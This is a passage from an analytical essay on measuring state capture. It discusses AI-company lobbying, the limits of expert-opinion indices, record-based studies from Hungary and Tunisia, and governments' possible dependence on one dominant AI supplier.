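AI companies can delay a law without funding election campaigns, although they did not get everything they wanted. Commissioners and senior officials must publish their meetings with lobbyists. Researchers could compare these records with successive drafts of the law.

### What opinions cannot measure

Most cross-country measures rest on what experts or managers believe. These people notice scandals, and more scandals come to light in countries that investigate the powerful. In South Korea, courts documented how Samsung won the support of the national pension fund. Ismail contrasts South Korea with the Democratic Republic of Congo, where it is hard even to name the people behind capture. An expert can rate both countries as captured but will know far more about capture in South Korea.

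Records can fill some of these gaps. Kaufmann describes a study of Hungarian public contracts from 2009 to 2012 that looked for warning signs such as unusually short bidding deadlines. Another study matched tax data with 220 firms that Tunisia had confiscated from the family of its ousted president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, and found that investment rules had favoured them. Researchers could identify the family's firms only because a revolution had exposed them, so a similar study of a family still in power would be much harder.

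The State Capture Index stops in 2022, before AI companies began spending heavily on politics. Even an updated version would leave out the main source of a dominant AI firm's power, which is government dependence on it, because none of the 19 indicators measures whether a government could replace a supplier. Norway could move its tax collection, hospitals and courts onto one company's models without any bribes or changes to the law, and its score would stay among the lowest in the world.
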